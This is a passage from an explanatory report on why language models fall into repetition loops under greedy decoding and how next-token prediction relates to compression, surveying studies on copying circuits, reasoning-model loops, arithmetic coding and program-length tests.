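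Li and colleagues looked for traces of the seed in the vectors of the last layer, where training should disturb them less than in the predicted tokens. They picked the 50 positions in these vectors that had the highest average values in an untrained network. They then trained the network on a large collection of web text and compared its values at these positions before and after training, over 10,000 random inputs. The correlations were small but consistently higher than for a network that had started from a different seed, although the two sets of correlations overlapped.

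They turned this into a test of whether two models share a starting point. For each of four seeds, the test linked the trained model to its own untrained version, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0006. Four comparisons of trained models with the untrained versions of other seeds gave p-values between 0.035 and 0.43, above the threshold of 0.01, even though all the models had been trained on the same text in the same order. The test still worked after further training on children's stories or on computer code.

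They also matched the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 to models that other groups made by training it further. That result isn't evidence about random starting weights, because these models share LLaMA-2's original training as well as its seed.

None of these tests measures repetition or complexity. A trained model can carry a detectable mark of its seed without the untrained network's tendency to repeat itself, so the mark's survival is not evidence that the trained model's simplicity preference began before training. Researchers could check this directly by having each Pythia checkpoint generate binary strings, as Goldblum and colleagues did with GPT-2, and tracking the strings' period lengths from the untrained network through the early repetitive phase to the finished model.

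## Why do trained models repeat themselves under greedy decoding?

Trained language models fall into repetition loops mainly because they have learned to copy from the text so far. Each copy makes the next one more probable, and greedy decoding never picks the less probable token that would break the cycle. The simplicity preference helps explain why loops last, but what starts them is less clear, and the preference explains that poorly.

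### What greedy decoding and beam search produce

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding method and counted a passage as looping if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Average surprise per token |
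|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 3.63 bits |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 0.58 bits |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% | 0.57 bits |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 4.51 bits |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 1.80 bits |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 0.36% | 3.71 bits |

The last column gives the average surprise, calculated from the paper's perplexities (perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprise). Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95 percent. The researchers wanted an alternative to sampling from all tokens, which rarely produced loops but often produced nonsense.

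Greedy decoding and beam search look for probable text, and GPT-2 assigns far higher probability to the loops than to what people write. At these rates, 200 tokens of greedy text have a total surprise of about 117 bits, compared with 726 bits for human text. So the loops don't come from a search that missed a better, more probable passage.

Holtzman and colleagues suspect that this gap is built into human language. People try not to state the obvious, so ordinary writing keeps moving from predictable words to surprising and informative ones. A passage made of the most predictable word at every step isn't typical of human writing.

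They also fed GPT-2 phrases repeated many times and found that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, whatever their length, and even for randomly sampled ones.

Beam search loops less often partly because wider beams produce shorter texts, which leave less room for a loop. With 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 Large tended to stop immediately after the prompt. Extra tokens lower a string's probability, so a thorough enough search may find that the most probable continuation is empty.

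### A three-word model that loops

A model can loop under greedy decoding even if none of its predictions is very confident. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three words, "and", "off" and "on", and chooses each word based only on the previous one.

| Previous word | Probability of "and" | Probability of "off" | Probability of "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| off | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
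| on | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

After "on", greedy decoding picks "and", and after "and" it picks "on", so the text repeats "on and on and on" without end. If the text starts with "off", the next word is also "and", which leads into the same loop.

Samples from this model almost never stay in the loop. Each pass through the two-word loop has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the ten words after an "on" follow the loop with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 410. For a hundred words, the probability is below 10⁻²⁶.

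Like the string of sixteen zeros in the earlier toy model, the loop is the most probable string of its length but is rare in samples. The ten-word loop is 143 times as probable as the average of the 59,049 possible ten-word continuations.

### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, started from models of this kind, known as Markov models, in which only the previous word matters. They summarised a model's tendency to repeat in one number:

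R = tr(B²)/m + tr(B⁴)/m² + tr(B⁶)/m³ + …

B is the table of next-word probabilities, and m is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The powers of B give the probabilities for several steps ahead. The trace, tr, sums a table's diagonal, which holds each word's probability of leading back to itself. The powers are even because a loop of k words counts as a repetition only after two rounds, which take 2k steps.

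For the three-word model under sampling, m is 3 and R is about 0.60. Greedy decoding changes the table so that each word has a single successor with probability 1, which makes m equal to 1. Both "and" and "on" return to themselves after every even number of steps, so the trace is 2 for each even number of steps and the sum is infinite.

Fu and colleagues then derived an upper limit on R that rises with a word's inflow, the sum of the probabilities with which all words lead to it. In the example, "and" has an inflow of 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 1.0 for "on" and 0.8 for "off". They argue that loops come from the language itself, because too many words have the same highly probable next word, and that high inflow matters more than high frequency.

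To test this, they merged strongly linked pairs, such as "involved in", into single tokens and trained a transformer on the merged text. In sampled text, the share of repeated phrases was 16 percent with merging, compared with 19 or 20 percent for the usual sampling methods at a similar perplexity. In greedy text from the ordinary model, the share was 73 percent.

The gain is modest, and a later paper, *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023), suggests that it comes from removing repeats from the training text, not from reducing inflow. The paper measures repetition as the share of word pairs in a text that duplicate another pair. Without merging, its GPT-2 model scored 47.1 percent under greedy decoding. Merging all high-inflow pairs, which cover 31 percent of the training words, reduced this to 41.9 percent. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that occur more than once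 in a passage reduced it to 43.6 percent, while affecting just 8 percent of the words. Merging an equally large random selection of high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.4 percent.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, looked for the effect in existing models. Starting from 96 random pairs of tokens, he repeatedly showed each model only the last two tokens, added the most probable next token, and recorded where the text ended up. In 12 of the 13 models he could compare, the most common end point was among the top tenth of tokens by inflow. But common tokens usually have high inflow, and when he compared each end point with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, it had higher inflow than they did in only one model.

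Another problem is that real models use far more than the previous word. If they used only the previous word, repeating a phrase several times couldn't change its probability, but Holtzman and colleagues had already found that it does.

### Each copy makes the next more probable

The feedback effect is clearest for whole sentences. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 750 million weights on Wikitext-103, which contains more than 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. When the model continued articles greedily, 44.2 percent of its four-word phrases were duplicates, compared with 1.1 percent in the original articles. For full sentences, the figures were 14.5 and 0.01 percent.

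The researchers then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens, and repeated each one 100 times. They compared the probability of each token in a repeated copy with the probability of the same token in the first copy. In all three sets, a single repetition raised the probability of more than 90 percent of tokens. With further repetitions, the probabilities rose almost without interruption until they levelled off.

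Sentences that started with a higher probability gained probability faster. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so its output is unusually likely to trigger the effect.

The loop in the three-word model doesn't get stronger with repetition, so sampling soon escapes from it. If repetition instead raised the probability of each loop word to 0.99, the loop would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, chance of surviving another 100 words of sampling. Sampling is much better at keeping a model out of loops than at getting it out of a loop that is well under way.

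Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by continuing to train their model on artificial texts, each made of one sentence repeated many times. A penalty pushed each token's probability down to half its value in the previous copy. After this training, called DITTO, the probability of a sentence dropped quickly as it was repeated. The model also predicted real text slightly better, with perplexity falling from 25.7 to 24.3, so the effect had not been useful for ordinary prediction.

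This model still repeated itself a lot under greedy decoding. Duplicates made up 2.9 percent of its sentences and 22.0 percent of its four-word phrases. The phrase rate was half what it was before, but still twenty times the human rate. Feedback between full sentences therefore can't be the only cause of repetition, although shorter phrases may still have reinforced themselves.

### Repeats in the training text

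Human writing contains many repeats, and models may learn to repeat from them. Li, Lan and colleagues sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how repetitive they were, divided each collection into six equal parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within each collection, the models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. The models' repetition rates were also more than ten times those of their training data.

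This alone doesn't show what causes loops, because repetitive passages may differ from others in many ways. Stronger evidence comes from repetition dropout, in which the researchers randomly hid 60 percent of the repeated phrases in each training passage from the attention layers. The model still had to predict every word, but it often couldn't look back at an earlier occurrence.

| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
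|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| FreeLaw (court documents) | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenWebText2 | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

The table gives the share of duplicate word pairs in greedy text. Hiding an equal number of random words helped much less, so the effect isn't just due to harder training.

The training text was the same in both cases, so the experiment changed how well the model could learn to use repeats. It therefore supports both the explanation that repetition comes from the data and the explanation that it comes from copying mechanisms inside the network, though the two are often treated as rivals. The data contain repeats, and the network learns to copy because copying predicts them.

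Learning to copy helps a model predict real text. Li, Lan and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikitext-103 and found that about half were there for grammatical reasons, while a quarter were related to the article's topic. When they hid the earlier occurrence of a topic word from an ordinary GPT-2 model, the word's probability fell noticeably, but hiding earlier occurrences of grammatical repeats made no difference. Accordingly, the models trained with repetition dropout predicted real text less well, by about a third of a bit per word on Wikitext-103.

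Training on conversations and instructions can also reduce loops. Before such training, 47.8 percent of the word pairs in the output of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights were duplicates. That fell to 15.1 percent after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with few repeats. It rose to 54.1 percent when the model was instead trained on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which contains about twice as many repeats as Alpaca. The two sets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the dropout experiment.

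Vera Zúñiga's census of 17 models shows that training data can't fully explain the repetition. GPT-Neo and Pythia are both EleutherAI transformers trained on the same text collection, the Pile. In Pythia with 160 million weights, 43 percent of the 96 starts ended in a token that repeated forever, usually a line break, compared with 5 percent in GPT-Neo with 125 million weights. Each family behaved similarly over a wide range of sizes. Larger GPT-Neo models also arrived at the line break most often, but they didn't stay on it.

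A rule that looks at only two tokens must eventually cycle, so a model with a low share in this census still loops, but it seldom settles on a single token. The results also depend on the very short context. In related work, Vera Zúñiga tested six models with a 16-token window, and the share fell to zero in four of them. His comparison shows that data and size don't determine which loop a model enters, but it is weak evidence of how often models loop in ordinary use.

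### Copying circuits and repetition neurons

Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, specialise in copying. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. If a text contains "iridium complexes" and "iridium" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "complexes".

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) searched the MLP sublayers for neurons involved in loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion weights. They then compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before a loop began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the most responsive ones grew more active as the loop continued. Most of these neurons were in the final layer, with a smaller group in the middle of the network.

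Switching these neurons off at the start of a loop reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. Switching off random neurons reduced it much less. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30 percent of the problem, and they leave the other 70 percent unexplained.

They also raised the activity of the neurons in the middle of normal texts. In a typical example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then began to copy sentences it had written before the intervention. So the neurons seem to trigger copying of earlier text, not just a preference for words that are easy to repeat. Raising the activity of random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, which suggests that almost any disturbance can push a model into repetition.

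The layers with many repetition neurons only partly match those with many induction heads. In Gemma-2B, some layers had many of both. In Pythia and LLaMA, the two sets of layers did not align strongly.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025) argue in *Repetitions are not all alike* that loops have more than one mechanism. They had Pythia models greedily continue the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences from the Pile, and 82 percent of the continuations became repetitive. They then showed the model each repeated passage twice, without its original context, to make the model copy it. Both kinds of prompt led to the same text, so any difference inside the network had to come from how the model produced it.

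The model with 1.4 billion weights was confident from the first cycle in loops that arose naturally. When it had to copy a passage out of context, its confidence was low at first and rose sharply after the second cycle. Part of this contrast comes from the experiment's design. The natural prompts included text leading up to the repeated passage, which the out-of-context copies lacked, and the researchers selected those prompts because the model had already generated the passage.

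The attention heads give better evidence. Two heads supported repetition with both kinds of prompt, but in natural loops they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when there was something to copy. A third head supported repetition only in natural loops, and a fourth only with the copying prompts. Most heads also slightly favoured the repeated text in natural loops, whereas with the copying prompts most were neutral and several worked against it. This suggests that a natural loop starts with many heads weakly favouring the same words, and that copying takes over once the text contains a pattern to copy.

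### Loops in reasoning models

Loops had become less of a problem as models grew and companies trained them on conversations, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models of up to 32 billion weights on the 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

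Every model looped at low temperature. The Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason looped 76 percent of the time with 1.5 billion weights and 37 percent of the time with 32 billion. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3 with 1.5 billion weights looped in 30 percent of its responses, but QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose output it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4 percent. The researchers attribute the loops to errors in learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly couldn't loop much more than the teacher.

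Looping is also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3 with 1.5 billion weights looped on 51 percent of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13 percent at the easiest. In one example, it kept restating an obvious fact about sorted letter pairs and never moved on. QwQ-32B made progress when it took over just before the loop began.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small transformer navigating a maze-like graph. A path led from the start node to a hub with five branches, only one of which reached the goal. In the training examples, each walk moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 at every node and returned to the start with probability 0.3.

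Choosing the right branch at the hub is hard to learn. A network that can't tell the five branches apart splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14, while returning to the start keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding then returns to the start every time it reaches the hub. The same loop would occur with three or more branches, but with two, each would have 0.35 and greedy decoding would move on. In the experiment, the network reached the goal under greedy decoding in 5.5 percent of cases, although choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20 percent.

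Another experiment removed this difficulty. The walker picked a branch at random and, if it was wrong, returned to the start to try again. The ideal network would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were slightly off and tended to be off in the same direction each time, so its top choice was the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the hub. Greedy decoding therefore kept trying the same wrong branch and reached the goal in 44 percent of cases, compared with about 99 percent when the decoding included some randomness. The loops also disappeared when the training examples made branches that the walker had already tried a little less likely.

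Raising the temperature fixes the second kind of loop but only hides the first. In a version of the difficult task whose training examples also explored wrong branches, the network needed an average of 67 steps at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would need 25. Similarly, small reasoning models rarely loop at high temperature but write longer answers than their teachers.

A very small share of looping training examples can make loops hard to leave. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the network's probability of returning to the start rose toward 1 the longer it had been looping. Without those examples, the probability stayed about the same however long the network had been looping.

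*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports a looser kind of loop, in which a model returns to a step it has already found to be wrong. These loops were common in failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems, though less common with larger models. They occurred under both nucleus sampling and greedy decoding, so randomness does not always prevent them.

### Are loops an instance of the simplicity preference?

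Goldblum and colleagues, and *Neural Redshift*, connect repetitive text with a general preference for simple sequences. Loops have short descriptions, but they are weak evidence for this connection because any deterministic procedure with limited memory eventually enters a cycle, whether or not it favors simple sequences. The idea is more useful if we ask what it predicts about when loops start, how they develop and which models produce them.

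A preference for simple sequences explains well why repetition continues once it starts. As with the repeating coin flips that GPT-3.5 continued, a short rule such as "keep repeating the last 20 tokens" becomes more likely relative to other rules with every cycle that fits it. This matches the rising probabilities that Holtzman and colleagues and Xu and colleagues observed. The rule would also often be right, since a document that has repeated a sentence fifty times is probably a list, a log file or an error, and will probably repeat it again.

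A preference for simple sequences doesn't have to favour the shortest loops. An instruction to copy from 20 tokens back takes only about four bits more than an instruction to copy the previous token. This fits the finding of Xu and colleagues that greedy text repeats whole sentences more than single words. If simplicity were measured by period length instead, a one-token loop would be twenty times simpler than a 20-token loop.

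But the strength of this feedback doesn't match the strength of the evidence for copying. Ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have a surprise of 156 bits, so one exact repeat is overwhelming evidence that the text is copying itself. Repeating an ordinary ten-token sentence provides only 36 bits of evidence, at the 3.6 bits per token that GPT-2 gives human text. A predictor that weighed only this evidence would become confident faster with the random sentences. Xu and colleagues found instead that models copy familiar text more readily, which suggests that copying is a learned and imperfect tendency.

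The preference for short descriptions also explains little about how loops start. In ordinary sampled text, GPT-2 Large looped no more often than people do, even though about half of the two-token strings sampled from it were repetitive. Those strings had no meaning, so there was little to predict except a pattern. A normal opening gives the model much more information, and repetition competes with sensible continuations. The preference isn't needed to explain the graph experiment, where repetition becomes the most likely choice because the model can't tell which sensible continuation is right, while the returning step keeps exactly the probability it had in the training data.

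Model size provides more direct evidence against the simplicity explanation. The preference for simple strings grew from GPT-2 Base to Large and from Ada to Davinci. If loops reflected the strength of that preference, they should also become more common as models grow. Instead, they became rarer in larger reasoning models, and Li, Lan and colleagues found that repetition fell sharply in Meta's OPT models as they grew to 6.7 billion weights, then levelled off. Larger models probably loop less because they are better at finding the next sensible step, so repetition is less often the most probable option.

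Repetition dropout removed most of the duplicate word pairs without changing the GPT-2 design, so most of the repetition depended on what the model had learned to do with repeats in its training text. The loops of trained models therefore cannot simply be left over from the shared directions that make untrained networks repetitive, or from the repetitive phase early in training.

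## What does predicting text have to do with compressing it?

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, can use a language model's probabilities to store any string in its total surprise plus at most 2 bits. GPT-2 Large gave its own 200-token greedy passages a total surprise of about 117 bits, and human passages of that length about 726. A greedy passage would fit into about 15 bytes and a human one into about 91, as long as whoever opens the file also has GPT-2 Large. High probability under a model therefore means a small file when that model is used to compress the string, so one common claim about the simplicity preference is true by definition.

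### From probabilities to a file

Arithmetic coding represents a string by a number between 0 and 1. The toy model with the tokens 0 and 1 gave the four tokens of `0101` the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. To encode this string, we start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it in proportion to the probabilities of the possible first tokens, with the lower part for 0 and the upper part for 1. We keep the part that belongs to the token that occurs, divide it in proportion to the probabilities of the possible second tokens, and so on.

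| Token | Probability | Remaining interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 to 0.45 | 0.18 |

The width of the final interval is the product of the four probabilities, which is the probability of the string. Any number in the interval identifies the string, so we look for a short binary code whose range fits inside it. Each binary digit halves the range. `0` stands for the numbers from 0 to 0.5, `01` for 0.25 to 0.5, `010` for 0.25 to 0.375, and `0101` for 0.3125 to 0.375. The last of these fits, so the code has four bits. It matches the string only by coincidence. The less probable string `0110` ends in the interval from 0.45 to 0.475, and its code, `011101`, has six bits.

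The receiver runs the same model and repeats the divisions. The number 0.3125 lies in the part for 0, so the first token is 0. Within that part it lies in the upper half, so the second token is 1. The receiver continues until it has the agreed number of tokens.

The code for a string with probability p is at most 2 bits longer than log₂(1/p). Cells of width 2^−k divide the line from 0 to 1, and each has a k-bit name. The string's final interval has width p. If it is at least two cells wide, it must contain a whole cell, because the first cell boundary inside it is less than a cell's width from its lower end. A k of at least log₂(1/p) + 1 is therefore enough, and rounding up to a whole number adds less than one more bit. This overhead arises once per file, however long the text is. Huffman coding, an older method, gives every symbol a code with a whole number of bits, as *An Introduction to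 Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) explains. Applied token by token, it would use at least one bit per token, or at least 200 bits for GPT-2's greedy passage, whose tokens have an average surprise of only 0.58 bits.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the word AIXI, which takes 7 bits instead of the 32 bits of plain text. The example is more useful for showing how the method works than how much space it saves, because its alphabet has only three letters. That allows 81 four-letter words, and 7 bits are enough to number them all.

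If a model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies, the file gets longer. Coding data from a source p with a model q takes, on average, the entropy of p plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch and is zero only when q equals p. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, but coding it with a model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 takes 1.03 bits on average.

This average is the loss that training reduces, so training a language model amounts to building a compressor for its training text. The coding step adds almost no overhead. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), compression performance depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's predictions.

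A compressor can also be used to predict text. If it stores a string in ℓ bits, we can assign the string a probability proportional to 2^−ℓ, so a possible next letter is more probable the less it lengthens the file. If adding an "e" leaves the file the same length and adding a "q" makes it a byte longer, "e" is 256 times as probable. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to continue a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords, and it produced jumbled letters. Gzip saves space by pointing back to whole phrases, and predicting one letter at a time mostly misses that saving. Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, continued the same article in grammatical English but fell into loops when continuing speech recordings.

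### What is true by definition

How far a model can compress a string depends only on the probability it gives the string, so "language models prefer what they can compress" is true by definition. It is true even of a model that prefers complicated strings. Suppose a model gives a probability of one half to a particular record of a million coin flips. It can compress that record to 2 bits, but only because the model itself contains the information about the flips. A standalone program that prints the record would probably have to be about a million bits long.

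A test of whether language models give high probability to simple strings should use a measure of simplicity chosen without reference to the model. Goldblum and colleagues did this by fixing their list of formulas before GPT-3 scored anything. Period length is also independent of the model. The rule lengths of Marty and colleagues are less clearly independent, because they depend on how easily networks learn each rule.

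Even if training makes models compress well, it need not make them prefer simple strings, because a compressor can be very good without any preference for short descriptions. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov code as its example. For binary strings, this code gives each symbol a probability of (occurrences of that symbol so far + ½)/(symbols so far + 1). It is a standard choice for coins of unknown bias.

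Sixteen zeros take 2.8 bits under this code. The alternating string takes 18.3 bits, more than the 16 bits it takes uncompressed. Every jumbled string with eight zeros and eight ones also takes 18.3 bits, because the code ignores order. So this code, like a pool of biased coins, has no general preference for simplicity.

### Compressing text, images and sound

Delétang and colleagues used arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors and tested them on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They also tested them on random bytes, which nothing should be able to compress. They compared the models with other compressors, including the general-purpose gzip and LZMA2 (used by 7zip), the image format PNG and the audio format FLAC.

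| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random bytes | Text, with the model's size counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 100.0% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 100.0% | 23.0% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 100.0% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 107.8% | 89.5% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 103.2% | 1,408.9% |
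| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% | 14,008.3% |

The figures are compressed sizes as percentages of the original size. For Chinchilla with 70 billion weights, the paper's abstract gives 43.4 percent on images and 16.4 percent on speech, both lower than the figures in its results table.

The language models were at a disadvantage because they processed the data in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, whereas the standard compressors in the table could use the whole file. On the same short pieces, gzip reduced the text only to 48.1 percent of its original size. But Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage on text may come from passages it was trained on. The image test probably favours the language models too, because the researchers laid out each patch as a single line of pixels, which loses some of the correlation between neighbouring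 rows.

Bad predictions can make a file larger. Delétang and colleagues had trained the small transformer only on Wikipedia, and it more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. A model that treated all bytes as equally likely would have left the files at their original size.

Llama 2 and Chinchilla were trained mainly on text, but they compressed images and speech better than formats designed for that kind of data. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the models picked up the regularities of each piece of data as they processed it. Consistent with this, the compression rate for most data improved quickly as the pieces got longer.

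This result also gives a little evidence about the simplicity preference. On data unlike their training text, the two large models did best on speech, then images, then random bytes. Gzip, a measure independent of the models, ranks the three in the same order. But three kinds of data are very few, and a model that only tracked how similar neighbouring values are might well give the same order.

### Counting the model as part of the file

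The last column of the table adds the size of the model, at 2 bytes per weight. Decompressing the file requires the model, so a fair comparison has to include it. The total for one gigabyte of data is then 14 gigabytes with Llama 2 and 140 with Chinchilla. Compressing the weights seems to help little, since gzip reduced those of a transformer with 38 million weights only to 92 percent of their original size.

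The model's weights take up the same space however much text it compresses, so with a large enough collection it would save more space than the weights occupy. At the rates in the table, and counting the weights, Llama 2 would compress better than LZMA2 after about 100 gigabytes of text, and Chinchilla would do so after about 950. Chinchilla would need roughly 20,000 gigabytes to do better than Llama 2, because it has more weights. In experiments with small transformers, Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of data had a best model size, beyond which additional weights took up more space than they saved.

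The transformer with 3.2 million weights still beats LZMA2 after this correction, with 17.7 percent against 23.0. Counting the weights also accounts for memorized text, since anything the model has memorized is stored in them.

A two-part code is a file that contains a model followed by the data encoded with that model. The length of the file plus the length of a decoder is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that makes the file shortest. Marty and colleagues used this principle to predict when a network stops using a simple rule.

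Goldblum and colleagues worked this out for labelled data, such as images with the name of the object in each. Let n be the number of examples and p a classifier, a model that gives a probability to each possible label. If the receiver already has the inputs, the sender needs to transmit only the classifier and the labels, and the bound for each label is

K(labels given inputs)/n ≤ cross-entropy in bits + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n.

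The cross-entropy is the average negative log probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, which is the average number of bits arithmetic coding uses per label. K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier. The term 2 log₂ K(p) is the number of bits used to mark where the classifier ends and the labels begin, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

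With ten possible labels, a plain list takes 3.32 bits per label. A classifier with a cross-entropy of 0.29 bits per label and a description of 100,000 bits would take 10.3 bits per label for 10,000 examples, far more than the list, but only 1.96 bits for 60,000 examples. The two methods break even at about 33,000 examples.

Goldblum and colleagues applied the scheme to real data after compressing the networks' weights. On most of the data tables they tried, small networks encoded the labels in much less space than a plain list would take. Image classifiers did the same for the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures. Random strings almost never shorten by that much, so the labels are almost certainly not random.

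They also applied the argument in reverse. Random labels can't be compressed, so the right-hand side of the bound can't fall much below the length of a plain list of the labels. With a billion random labels, a classifier that can be described in a million bits can beat the cross-entropy of guessing by at most about 0.001 bits per label, so a network can fit random labels only by storing them in its weights.

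The bound supports the claim that real labels follow rules a network can express briefly. It doesn't measure which rules the network would prefer if several fit the data equally well.

Online coding compresses data with a neural network without sending the network's weights. The sender starts with an untrained network, encodes a piece of the data with it, trains it on that piece and moves on to the next. The receiver starts from the same seed, decodes the first piece, trains on it in the same way and so always has the network needed for the next piece. The file's length is the length of the training program plus the total surprise over all the pieces. Delétang and colleagues note that this compresses better than two-part coding when networks are very large, but both sides have to do all the training. An untrained network's preferences would also matter directly in this setting, because its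 bad predictions on the first pieces make the file longer.

### Asking for the program itself

A predictor gives only probabilities, but one can also ask a chatbot for a short program that outputs a sequence. The length of the shortest such program is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models sequences of up to 128 bytes, written as numbers, and asked for the shortest Python program that would output each one. The data were Wikipedia text, human DNA, speech in three encodings, and synthetic sequences generated by random short programs. The researchers ran every program and divided the gzipped size of each correct one by the gzipped size of its sequence. A ratio above 1 means that gzip alone did better.

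| Data | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o length ratio | Llama 3.1 405B correct | Llama length ratio | o1-mini correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | 35.6% | 1.66 | 71.2% |
| Speech, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 15.0% | 1.66 | 42.0% |
| Speech, sound features | 83.8% | 1.33 | 29.6% | 1.58 | 81.4% |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 24.8% | 2.06 | 57.4% |
| Text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 6.5% | 3.17 | 44.4% |
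| Synthetic sequences | 44.7% | 1.65 | 33.3% | 2.18 | 47.0% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, both did poorly, and their correct programs were longer on average than the gzip files. OpenAI's o1-mini, which writes out reasoning before it answers, was correct about as often as GPT-4o on a sample of 500 sequences.

The results on natural data make the models look better than they were. Yoran and colleagues read 25 correct programs for each model and kind of data, and on natural data almost all of them just contained the sequence. One of Llama's programs split the numbers of an audio clip into ten lists and joined them again. On the synthetic sequences, only 20 percent of the correct programs were copies. A typical program that wasn't a copy described a sequence as a range of rising numbers, seven 80s, five 26s, a list of fifteen irregular numbers, another range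 and seven more 80s. Most errors were slips such as repeating a number too many or too few times.

Compressors usually do better on longer sequences, because there are more patterns to find. As sequences of 8-bit speech grew from 16 to 128 bytes, gzip's output fell from 97 to 62 percent of the original size, but the share of Llama's programs that were correct fell from 47 to 14 percent.

Training can fix this for one kind of synthetic data. Yoran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on a million synthetic sequences, each paired with a program that produces it, written in a small custom language. The model then found a correct program for 92.5 percent of new synthetic sequences and compressed them to 38 percent of their size, compared with 59 percent for gzip on the whole file. On natural data, it almost never produced a correct program.

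The choice of reference machine matters here as much as in theory. With a compact encoding for the small language, the programs from a trained model with 1.5 billion weights also compressed the sequences better than gzip did. Stored as plain text, the same programs took more than five times as much space as the sequences.

These results are old for this field. In June 2026, the test's public leaderboard, *The KoLMogorov-Test*, still listed no model newer than those in the paper, so we don't have good evidence of how current models would do.

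Poor results on this test don't count against a simplicity preference. GPT-3 could give the continuation of 0, 3, 8, 15 a high probability without being able to write down (2 + i) × i. Yoran and colleagues' figures show the gap between predicting a sequence and writing a program for it. When they used a model with 1.5 billion weights as a predictor with arithmetic coding, it compressed 128-byte pieces to 59 percent of their size, averaged over the six kinds of data, compared with 99 percent for gzip. The 59 percent leaves out the model's weights, which anyone decoding the files would need, whereas a short Python program needs only Python.

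### Why good compressors miss short programs

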